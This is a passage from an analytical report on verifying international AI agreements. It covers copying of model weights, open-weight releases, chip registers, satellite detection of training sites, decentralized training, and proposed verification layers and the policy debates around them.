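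Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could learn to verify rules on computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in drones and other mobile weapons, where inspectors would have to examine both the weapon and its software. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rule covering every use of a model requires inspectors to know about every copy.

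### Weights as an object

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A fast network link carries 10 gigabits a second, so the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes and would take about 21 minutes.

The size of the file also depends on how precisely it stores each weight. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a news report in Chinese, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes with four. Compression usually reduces quality somewhat, but it would still make a limit on file size largely ineffective.

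The IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. As metal, it would fill about a litre and a half. Anyone who takes it has to move it, it gives off some radiation, and inspectors who weigh what remains will find 25 kilograms missing. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged. Material accounting relies on removals reducing the stock, so it cannot detect copying.

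A state cannot prove that it has destroyed a model or a cyber weapon. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could check its uranium against production records. Training records might show that a model once existed, but not how many copies remain.

The best alternative is probably to monitor a model from the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre under strong security. Inspectors would need an unbroken record, like the continuity of knowledge that nuclear inspectors lost in Iran. If nuclear inspectors regain access to Iran's uranium, they can at least measure what is left, but after a gap in monitoring a model, no measurement could rule out a copy elsewhere.

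Inspectors could not tell what the model was for by examining the file either. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) rates general-purpose models as fairly low in distinctiveness because they are cheap to adapt. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could also help an army decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. Inspectors would have to run and test a model to learn what it can do, and its owner could still train it further after they left.

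### Seed cultures and cyber weapons

Weights have something in common with both of the weapons that have proved hardest to inspect.

| | Seed culture | Cyber weapon | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first one | Often possible in a small laboratory | Skilled people and ordinary computers | A large data centre, for a leading model |
| Making another | Hours or days of growth | Seconds | Minutes or hours |
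| Using it | Growing it in quantity and spreading it | An ordinary computer | From one graphics card to thousands of AI chips |
| What ends its usefulness | The loss of every sample | A software fix | Better models, gradually |

Model weights are most like seed cultures when it comes to disarmament. With either, a state can keep something small and later rebuild a large capability from it, so destroying a visible stockpile proves little. Weights are easier to keep, because they need no freezer and every copy can be exact. But the largest models need chips that only a few companies make, whereas a seed culture can grow in a fermenter that a brewery might own.

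Cyber weapons resemble model weights physically, since both are files. But once a cyber weapon is known, a fix can make it useless, whereas no fix can disable a model that someone else already has. A state could therefore let inspectors test a model without ruining it, as long as they did not take a copy. Production also differs, since a few people with laptops can make a cyber weapon, but the first copy of a leading model usually comes from a site that satellites can see.

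Outsiders therefore have the best chance of noticing a powerful model during its training, and much of that chance is gone once the weights exist. In this respect AI is less like missiles, which remain visible in their silos, and more like a biological weapon that was developed in an unusually large laboratory.

### What publication does

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these models are called *open-weight* models. Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, and TechNode reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do on real users' tasks, placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

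Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to examine. Any government can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, test it and learn a good deal about what Moonshot can build, without inspectors. Verification usually requires persuading a state to reveal something, but here a company has revealed it voluntarily.

But publication all but ends the chance of controlling who has the model. Moonshot could remove the file from Hugging Face, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies and could train them further for purposes Moonshot never intended. A later treaty could forbid new releases, which are conspicuous by nature. It could also make old ones less convenient to get by forbidding companies to host them, but it could not eliminate the copies people already had.

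The timing of an agreement matters more for models than for most weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate over missiles for years and still destroy the ones they had built in the meantime. If governments agree on a limit only after developers have published models that exceed it, the limit can cover only later models.

### Chips as a partial handle

Weights do nothing without hardware to run them. Harack and colleagues base their proposals on this fact, because chips are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms. 问舟 likewise stresses that being able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't mean being able to run it, since even the compressed version is far too large for a home computer with a single graphics card.

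The chip supply limits how many copies of a large model can run at once and how fast they work. A state with 10,000 suitable chips can run about 1,250 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy, however many times it duplicates the file. Inspectors could use a register of chips to estimate how large the state's AI workforce could be, even if they never learned which models it was using.

This gives much less control over whether anyone can run a copy at all. Researchers may be unable to account for about a million of the world's leading AI chips. If these were all older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and each copy of Kimi K3 needed 32 of them, they could still run about 31,000 copies. A register that missed only one chip in a thousand would leave about 20,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips untracked, enough for more than 600 copies.

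The register would also have to cover more than one country's chips. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on two of its systems, so American control over Nvidia's sales would not be enough to stop others from using the model. And a register of AI chips would probably leave out the 16-gigabyte graphics cards that can run Gemma, since people also buy them to play games.

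## How the visibility of AI is changing

Developers train the most advanced AI models at ever larger sites, which satellites can easily find. This would make it easier to enforce a treaty meant to stop anyone from pushing ahead of the current leaders. But training a model of any fixed ability takes less hardware every year, so inspectors enforcing a ban on a particular dangerous ability would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

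### The largest sites keep growing

The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if that growth continued until 2030, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as they did at the time of the calculation.

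Developers have increased the computation used in training about fivefold a year by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, so the speed of the whole cluster must have grown about 3.6 times a year. If chips do 1.2 to 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, a cluster's power use has to grow two to three times a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, they will need even more chips to keep increasing computation at the same rate.

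Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center. Epoch AI's trends page lists it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although the comparison with Horinger used about 1.1 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so analysts have many chances to spot it in satellite images, just as attachés had many chances to spot battleships under construction.

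### The same ability needs less hardware

Researchers agree that better algorithms and training data are rapidly cutting the compute needed for a given ability, but they disagree about the rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the requirement falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between two and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is at the high end. It gets a factor of either 16 or 60 a year from the same data, depending on how it combines the results, and its best estimate is about 20.

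Lower estimates mostly come from older or narrower data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on estimates equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 a year for image recognition, 2.7 for training language models up to 2023, and 3.2 for running open-weight models.

One reason for the disagreement is that developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

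Another problem is *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, which makes progress look faster. But the lower figure may be the relevant one for a treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat could distil a large model that someone else had already published.

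The gains from better algorithms also seem to depend on scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the design behind today's language models needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in very small runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Small runs may therefore have gained less than the headline rates suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if developers stopped increasing their compute, better algorithms might eventually stop making models more capable. A cap on training could then slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, but it would also give developers more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

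*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports treating the compute used for the most advanced models and the compute needed for modest ability as separate trends. Over the period it covers, compute for the most advanced models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements that all developers shared made training only 7.5 times more efficient. But the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

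### How long a size limit stays useful

The power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls as chips and software improve:

power after *t* years = starting power ÷ (*h* × *s*)ᵗ.

Here *h* is the factor by which computation per watt improves each year, and *s* is the factor by which the compute needed falls. Suppose *h* is 1.6 and *s* is 3, so the power needed falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. A training run that needs 130 megawatts today, enough for 100,000 H100s, would need about 27 megawatts after one year, 6 after two and 1 after three.

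The gain from chips may be smaller than that. By the figures given earlier, a GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but needs about 1.6 times as much power once cooling is included, so it does about 1.6 times as much computation per watt. The two chips reached customers roughly three years apart, so the gain is only about 1.2 times a year, though it is larger for work that can use less precise numbers. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 times a year is for computation per dollar, which doesn't determine how much a satellite can see.

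The table combines the lower rate for chips with several estimates for software. The last column shows when the run would fit in a 10-megawatt site, which is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect even when nobody is hiding it.

| Chips (*h*) | Software (*s*) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3 | 27 MW | 6 MW | 1 MW | 20 months |
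| 1.2 | 2 | 54 MW | 23 MW | 9 MW | 35 months |
| 1.2 | 3 | 36 MW | 10 MW | 3 MW | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 10 | 11 MW | 0.9 MW | 80 kW | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 50 | 2 MW | 40 kW | 0.6 kW | 8 months |

If Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of software progress is right, satellites could be relied on for about a year. The bottom row's three-year figure of 0.6 kilowatts is hard to believe, because that would not power a single H100. But even at the slowest rate, satellites could be relied on for less than three years.

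If training the dangerous model took 1,300 megawatts today instead of 130, inspectors would gain only another 11 months at the middle estimate of ten times a year. A state could also use fewer chips and train for four times as long. It would then need a quarter of the power and could use a 10-megawatt site about seven months sooner.

A limit on the number of operations also becomes outdated, but only because software improves. If software became ten times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to 10²⁵ after two years to cover systems of the same ability. A 10-megawatt site can perform 10²⁵ operations in weeks.

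These calculations assume steady rates, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could speed up software progress. Epoch AI's article estimates a roughly 15 per cent chance that fully automating this research would produce a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year, enough for one chip to do the work of 100,000. A shortage of compute would more likely prevent such a gain, according to the article.

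### Training across many sites

Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Large companies do this by linking their data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Microsoft has joined sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96 per cent of the speed of a single site.

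This kind of dispersal hides very little. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run among 23 American sites. The cables would add less than 1 per cent to the construction cost, and communication would add at most 5 per cent to the training time. But each site would still use at least 300 megawatts, and connecting them would mean laying 4,800 kilometres of cable. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get the power, because it is simpler to run.

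Training over ordinary internet connections is a bigger problem for inspectors. In a normal run, chips exchange results constantly, which would take far too long over the internet. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps and then share a heavily compressed summary of its results. Google DeepMind (2026) has tested one such method that keeps training when whole groups of chips fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, and that the model did as well on standard tests as one trained at a single site.

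*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run over the public internet. About 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights. They alternated between working separately for 20 minutes and exchanging results for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run.

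The finished model scored about as well as one that Meta released in 2023. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Training the model took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the internet had been growing about 20 times a year, four times as fast as the most advanced training. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to do so this decade. Splitting the work among eight groups of chips instead of one also wastes the equivalent of a third of the compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as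 a single site.

This gap gives little protection to a treaty that aims to keep a fixed ability out of reach. If software progress makes training ten times more efficient each year, it would offset a sixfold waste of compute in about nine months. In about three years, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could produce a model as capable as Grok 4, or somewhat later if small runs gain less from that progress.

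Those runs are also weak evidence of what a state could do with its own money and cables. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that watching only the largest data centres would encourage cheaters to spread training among smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might therefore have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, about half the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect.

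A state that used many sites would give inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a small data centre is not suspicious in itself, so they would still have to show that the one they found was part of something larger.

### Power, orbit and the growing stock of chips

Some developers now generate their own electricity. In their early stages, Colossus and a Meta site called Orion each drew hundreds of megawatts from off-grid generators. An analyst who relied on utility records would miss some of that power. But the turbines at Colossus were visible from above, and a very large site would need a gas pipeline. In late 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

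Google and SpaceX have described plans for data centres in orbit. Radar and telescopes could track these easily, since a 100-megawatt data centre would need roughly 300,000 square metres of solar panels. But inspectors could not visit them to check the chips, and counting panels would not show what the chips were computing.

The number of chips outside any register probably matters more. Epoch AI's trends page estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if 1 per cent of sales always went unregistered, the unregistered computing power added each quarter would grow about 16-fold in three years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the leading developers, so monitoring only those companies would miss most of it.

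### Whether to agree early

Centrifuges also made uranium enrichment harder to see, but the change was much slower than in AI. Over several decades, the move from gaseous diffusion to modern centrifuges cut the electricity needed to enrich one bomb's uranium about fiftyfold. If the power needed for a given AI model fell 12-fold each year, it would fall that far in 19 months. A better centrifuge also does not reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how little compute could produce a dangerous model.

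*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments should act soon if they want to keep the option of restraining AI. Barnett works at MIRI, which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. But the argument for acting early is about which changes governments could undo, so it does not depend on that belief.

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including further algorithmic progress and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six more, such as the spread of untracked chips, would be difficult to reverse. Nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so governments might find out only after they had waited too long. Barnett therefore recommends relatively cheap steps now, such as tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in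 a few places and sharing information with rivals.

If sales of AI computing power keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the chips sold in any two-year period will make up about 84 per cent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of that period. A register of new chips would therefore cover most of the total within two years of starting, whenever it started, even if it included no older chips. But each year of delay would multiply the computing power missing from the register by 2.5.

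One argument against an early agreement is that the tools for verifying one are not ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. Baker and colleagues think states will be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but a government that agreed to a strict limit now would have to rely mainly on visits, informants and its own spies.

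Demand for a limit may also grow. Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to agree to intrusive inspections today. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a narrow escape from one, could change their minds, much as the Cuban missile crisis led to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. An early limit would delay useful models as well as harmful ones, and it could be set at the wrong level because researchers still cannot reliably say which abilities are dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that even monitoring, without safeguards, could hold back innovation and concentrate information and power.

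Another difficulty is that a fixed limit on training becomes less effective over time, even if it is signed early, as the calculations above show. Barnett's proposed regime would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, but this research leaves a much smaller physical footprint than training does. Barnett suggests tracking and interviewing the relatively few people who can advance the field, which would help less if AI systems did the research themselves.

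The case for acting early is much stronger for a chip register than for a fixed limit on training. A register stays useful as algorithms improve, and governments could use it later for whatever limit they chose. A register might still be hard to negotiate because it would reveal so much.

Verification has sometimes become easier with time, as it did between 1964, when a missile freeze failed, and 1972, when it succeeded. Satellites improved in those years, and missiles also became easier to tell apart from space launchers. Sensors for AI may improve too, but training is becoming harder to distinguish from inference.

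## Whether AI can be made easier to verify

Vaynman and Volpe think inspections of AI would expose too much for any rival to accept. They argued this again in September 2025 in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), calling efforts to control AI itself "doomed to fail". In July 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

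### Military systems and large computations

The two groups are partly discussing different things. Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with what a state uses AI for. Software that plans a company's deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of drones, so to find out which it was doing, inspectors would have to examine the software, the training data and how the state used both. They might then learn how the state's weapons choose targets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, noting that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is spreading through all of a country's forces.

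Harack and colleagues ask whether the chips in a data centre ran only computations that a rule allows. An inspector could answer that without knowing whether the work was military. The group's ratings of six kinds of agreement depend heavily on what states would be verifying.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
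| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The two groups nearly agree about weapons. They disagree mainly about whether inspectors at data centres can confirm that a computation followed the rules without learning anything else about it. If they can, inspections would give the other side less of an advantage, and more agreements would be safe to sign.

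Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across small sites at little cost, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. By making the last two, they answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection in principle. But the favourable rating for data centres relies on equipment that states would still have to develop and install, and the five-year estimate for doing so is a judgement.

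A rule on data centres would also achieve less than a rule on military AI. It could limit the largest models, but an army could still put a permitted model in a drone.

### From a declaration to a repeated calculation

Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by the access they need. Satellites need none, inspections need the inspected state's consent, and some methods need special rules for the chips. Most proposals combine all three kinds and begin with a declaration.

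A state would list its large data centres and the number and type of chips in each. Inspectors would compare the list with the chipmakers' sales records, then visit to read serial numbers and seal the equipment. Nuclear inspectors already know these methods. Daley describes a more extensive agreement, in which the United States and China would also declare any training run above a set size before it began. Cloud companies and laboratories would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office would compare these with the chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

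These records would come from the companies and states under inspection. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Several designs therefore collect evidence that would be hard for the operator to fake.

One of them, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, relies mainly on network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. The system would work roughly like this:

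1. The taps record the traffic, and the operator keeps the recordings.
2. Equipment that both sides trust calculates a *hash* of each recording, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the recording. Inspectors receive the hashes, so the operator can no longer rewrite the past.
3. Inspectors pick some recordings at random.
4. Computers in a sealed room with no outside connection check those recordings against the hashes and against the declared work.
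5. Only the result leaves the room.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *f* of the recordings contain evidence of forbidden work, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If inspectors sampled 500 recordings, they would have a 99 per cent chance of catching a cheater whose forbidden work took up 1 per cent of all the recordings, but only a 5 per cent chance if it took up one in 10,000. A large training run would take up much more than one in 10,000, but a few runs of a forbidden model might not.

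The chips could also record which programs they run. When such a chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries an approved digital signature, a step called *secure boot*. It then hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector can compare the signed hash with that of a program both sides have approved. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they also point to severe security problems, since each side would have to trust chips that the other side's companies might have made. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and states might have to replace many of the chips they already own.

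Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. During training, the operator would save a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and give inspectors a hash of each copy. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies. A trusted computer would start from the earlier one, repeat the declared steps on the declared data, and check that the result matched the later one. Repeating a thousandth of a run on 100,000 chips would take only about 100 chips of the same type working for as long as the original run.

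Neither side would want the other to own those 100 chips, because the chips would handle the model itself. Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a data centre that both sides inspect and secure, and that would release only the answers. A *Lawfare* article on privacy-preserving computation explains the underlying idea. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the program ran correctly but sees only the result.

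Two technical difficulties remain. Chips can get slightly different answers from the same calculation if they add numbers in a different order, so the checking computer has to tolerate small differences. A cheater might exploit that tolerance. An operator might also write code that passes the check while doing something else. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to test for such code.

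Repeating the declared work would not reveal work that the operator had left out. Inspectors would therefore also do a sum much like the one for nuclear material:

unexplained computation = what the chips could have done − what the operator declared.

They would estimate the first figure from the number of chips and from power sensors. If the estimate was off by 5 per cent at a site that can perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be unexplained. That is 50 times the strictest limit that researchers have proposed, but a twentieth of the loosest. As at the Rokkasho plutonium plant, a small percentage error matters more at a large site.

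People may notice violations that the equipment misses, and a whistleblower programme would give staff a safe and confidential way to report them. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 87 per cent for a project with 200 such people, but only 18 per cent for one with 20. A government that chose loyal staff and watched their families could reduce these chances a lot. Automation could too, because a project that used AI systems for most of its research would need fewer people.

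### Six layers and their shared weaknesses

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, and that several together would make up for one another's failures.

| Layer | What it could catch if other layers fail | What could defeat it | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A false account of what a chip ran | A hidden flaw or an untrusted maker | Some features common, hard problems unsolved |
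| Network taps | Undeclared work on chips with false logs | Work that sends little data between chips | Designs needed |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated calculations | Work missing from the logs and the network records | Work disguised as waste or poor efficiency | Sensors and trusted computers needed |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and tampering with equipment | A few loyal accomplices | Nearly ready |
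| Staff interviews | Contradictions in the official account | Staff who lie well | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites | Good secrecy | In use, but hard for other states to check |

Suppose each of the six layers has a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation. If the layers fail independently, all six will miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time. But one method of tampering might defeat all three technical layers, and strict control of staff might defeat all three that depend on people. There would then be only two independent chances of detection, and a violation would escape 25 per cent of the time. The technical layers are also mainly useful at sites that inspectors know about, so they would help less with a secret data centre.

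The scheme can check compliance with many kinds of rule besides a limit on size. A treaty could require developers to test a model for its ability to help make weapons before they release it widely. Inspectors would then confirm that the developer had tested the same model it was running in its data centres. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to show that passing the test made the model safe.

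### Prototypes so far

The most concrete results of 2026 are the experiments that identified training from a chip's power use and other readings. Other parts of the verification system are less advanced. In August, *If you can't trust then verify* explained a draft scheme for data centres and invited readers to help develop it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's work on tools such as network taps and power monitors. Amodo also wants a tool that proves a chip's memory has been wiped, which could stop an operator from keeping a forbidden model there. Because some tools can check only one claim, Amodo says it needs governments and companies to choose which claims matter most.

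OpenMined, which develops software for working with private data, has demonstrated part of the approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on data they kept private from one another. Daley mentions another experiment that measured and reduced how much information leaked during six small verification tasks. In these tests the participants cooperated or the tasks were narrow, but a state trying to cheat would have skilled engineers and physical control of its own chips.

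In an earlier study of nuclear treaties, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) concluded that with enough preparation, AI would be no harder to verify than the weapons those treaties covered. He recommended building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted to. This seems more realistic than waiting for all six layers to be ready, since counting chips and protecting whistleblowers do not depend on the unfinished technology.

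### Making military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose leaving AI itself unlimited and trying to keep weapons that use it easy to recognise. AI tends to remove the differences between military and civilian technology that inspectors rely on. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could put missiles on an automated cargo ship and leave it looking like any other. An army could retrain a civilian drone's software for war in hours instead of months.

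They want the leading AI states and companies to form a cartel that sets common standards for military AI. The standards might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on distinctive chips, stay on separate networks or record their reasoning in a form people can follow. Members would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that ignored the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

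Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe point to certified wood, which sells at a higher price, and to American chemical firms, which could have lost up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention had shut them out of markets. Governments can also provide services that companies cannot, such as the customs checks that help keep conflict diamonds out of trade.

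Under the proposal, a watermark would identify a system as military, but an unmarked system could still be military. SALT II avoided this problem by counting any bomber that looked like a cruise-missile carrier as one, so ambiguity worked against the bomber's owner. An AI cartel would need a similar penalty for unmarked systems, and inspectors would have to find those systems first. Audits of military software would also bring back the disclosure problem that led Vaynman and Volpe to reject arms control for AI.

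The proposal for an AI cartel leaves the detailed rules to a later study but sets two conditions for the cartel to work. Members must be unable to gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating in secret, and the rules must not expose companies' private information. The proposal rejects a scheme led by one country, partly on the grounds that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. Software does lack them, but chipmaking depends on a single supplier of the best lithography machines.

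### When better monitoring reveals more

Daley doubts that better sensors would make agreement easier, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also uncover secrets. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

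He describes a loop in which a state that fears such analysis supplies less data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. Better technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's answer is *filterability*, a requirement that the system separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected and kept. This seems workable for some secrets, because one yes-or-no answer a day can carry at most 365 bits in a year, while a model with a trillion weights takes up about 8 trillion. Such answers could not leak the model, though their timing might show when a laboratory was training one. Engineers can therefore protect a model's weights, the most valuable secret, much more easily than the pace of a country's AI programme.

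Governments have also escaped this loop before, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled Soviet complaints about the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. That dispute concerned one machine at one factory gate and came after the treaty was in force. An AI treaty would need many such settlements, probably before anyone signed.

Daley therefore wants American and Chinese experts to test equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades testing methods for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but AI is changing too fast to take that long. He suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. The verification system must also raise an alarm during training, because a warning is too late once someone has copied the finished model.

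### An industry instead of a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call the whole approach a "category error". They see AI as an industrial base of chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, which nobody can count and cap like missiles. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. They add that Claude, an Anthropic AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

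Counting AI models would achieve little. Counting AI chips, however, would mean tracking a scarce input, as inspections of uranium enrichment do, and states have accepted those inspections. Many more businesses need chips than need enriched uranium, which would make verification more intrusive and expensive, but not meaningless.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and they cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. They acknowledge that enforcement is currently poor, because servers are smuggled and Chinese customers rent restricted chips online. Export controls can succeed by slowing a rival, so they can work despite more violations than a treaty cap could. Better records of where chips go would help enforce either policy.

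Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to sign a limit, break it, and benefit while American companies obey. They point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Verification would not have helped, because those countries were unwilling to respond. They also think China wants limits because it is behind. If so, the United States has less reason to agree while it expects to stay ahead, however good the monitoring is.

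### Definitions and worst cases

Nuclear experts have a different complaint about the proposals. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that AI researchers often mix two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards check that a country isn't using its civilian programme to make weapons, while arms control treaties check that rivals are keeping to limits they have negotiated. The distinction affects what inspectors have to find. Safeguards are based on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent amount of AI computing power.

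Panda and McKeon call definitions annoying but critical. Many AI terms have no settled definition. For example, it is unclear whether "training" includes the rollouts in reinforcement learning. Before the US–China talks of 2026, one analyst expected the two sides to start with something as basic as defining a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

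Panda and McKeon also advise against designing verification around the worst case. No inspectors could prove that a country has no hidden chips, so a government that insists on such proof is in effect refusing any agreement. The standard the United States used in the 1970s, timely detection of a militarily significant violation, is easier to meet. It suits limits on very large computations, where a few hundred missing chips would make little difference, but works much less well for a ban on a dangerous model, which a single eight-chip machine may be enough to run.

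They think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and expect the same for AI. Even so, they recommend doing the technical work now and propose regular exchanges between experts. A good precedent came in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments then agreed on verification rules for treaties that had waited more than a decade for ratification.

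### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, counts this as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks.

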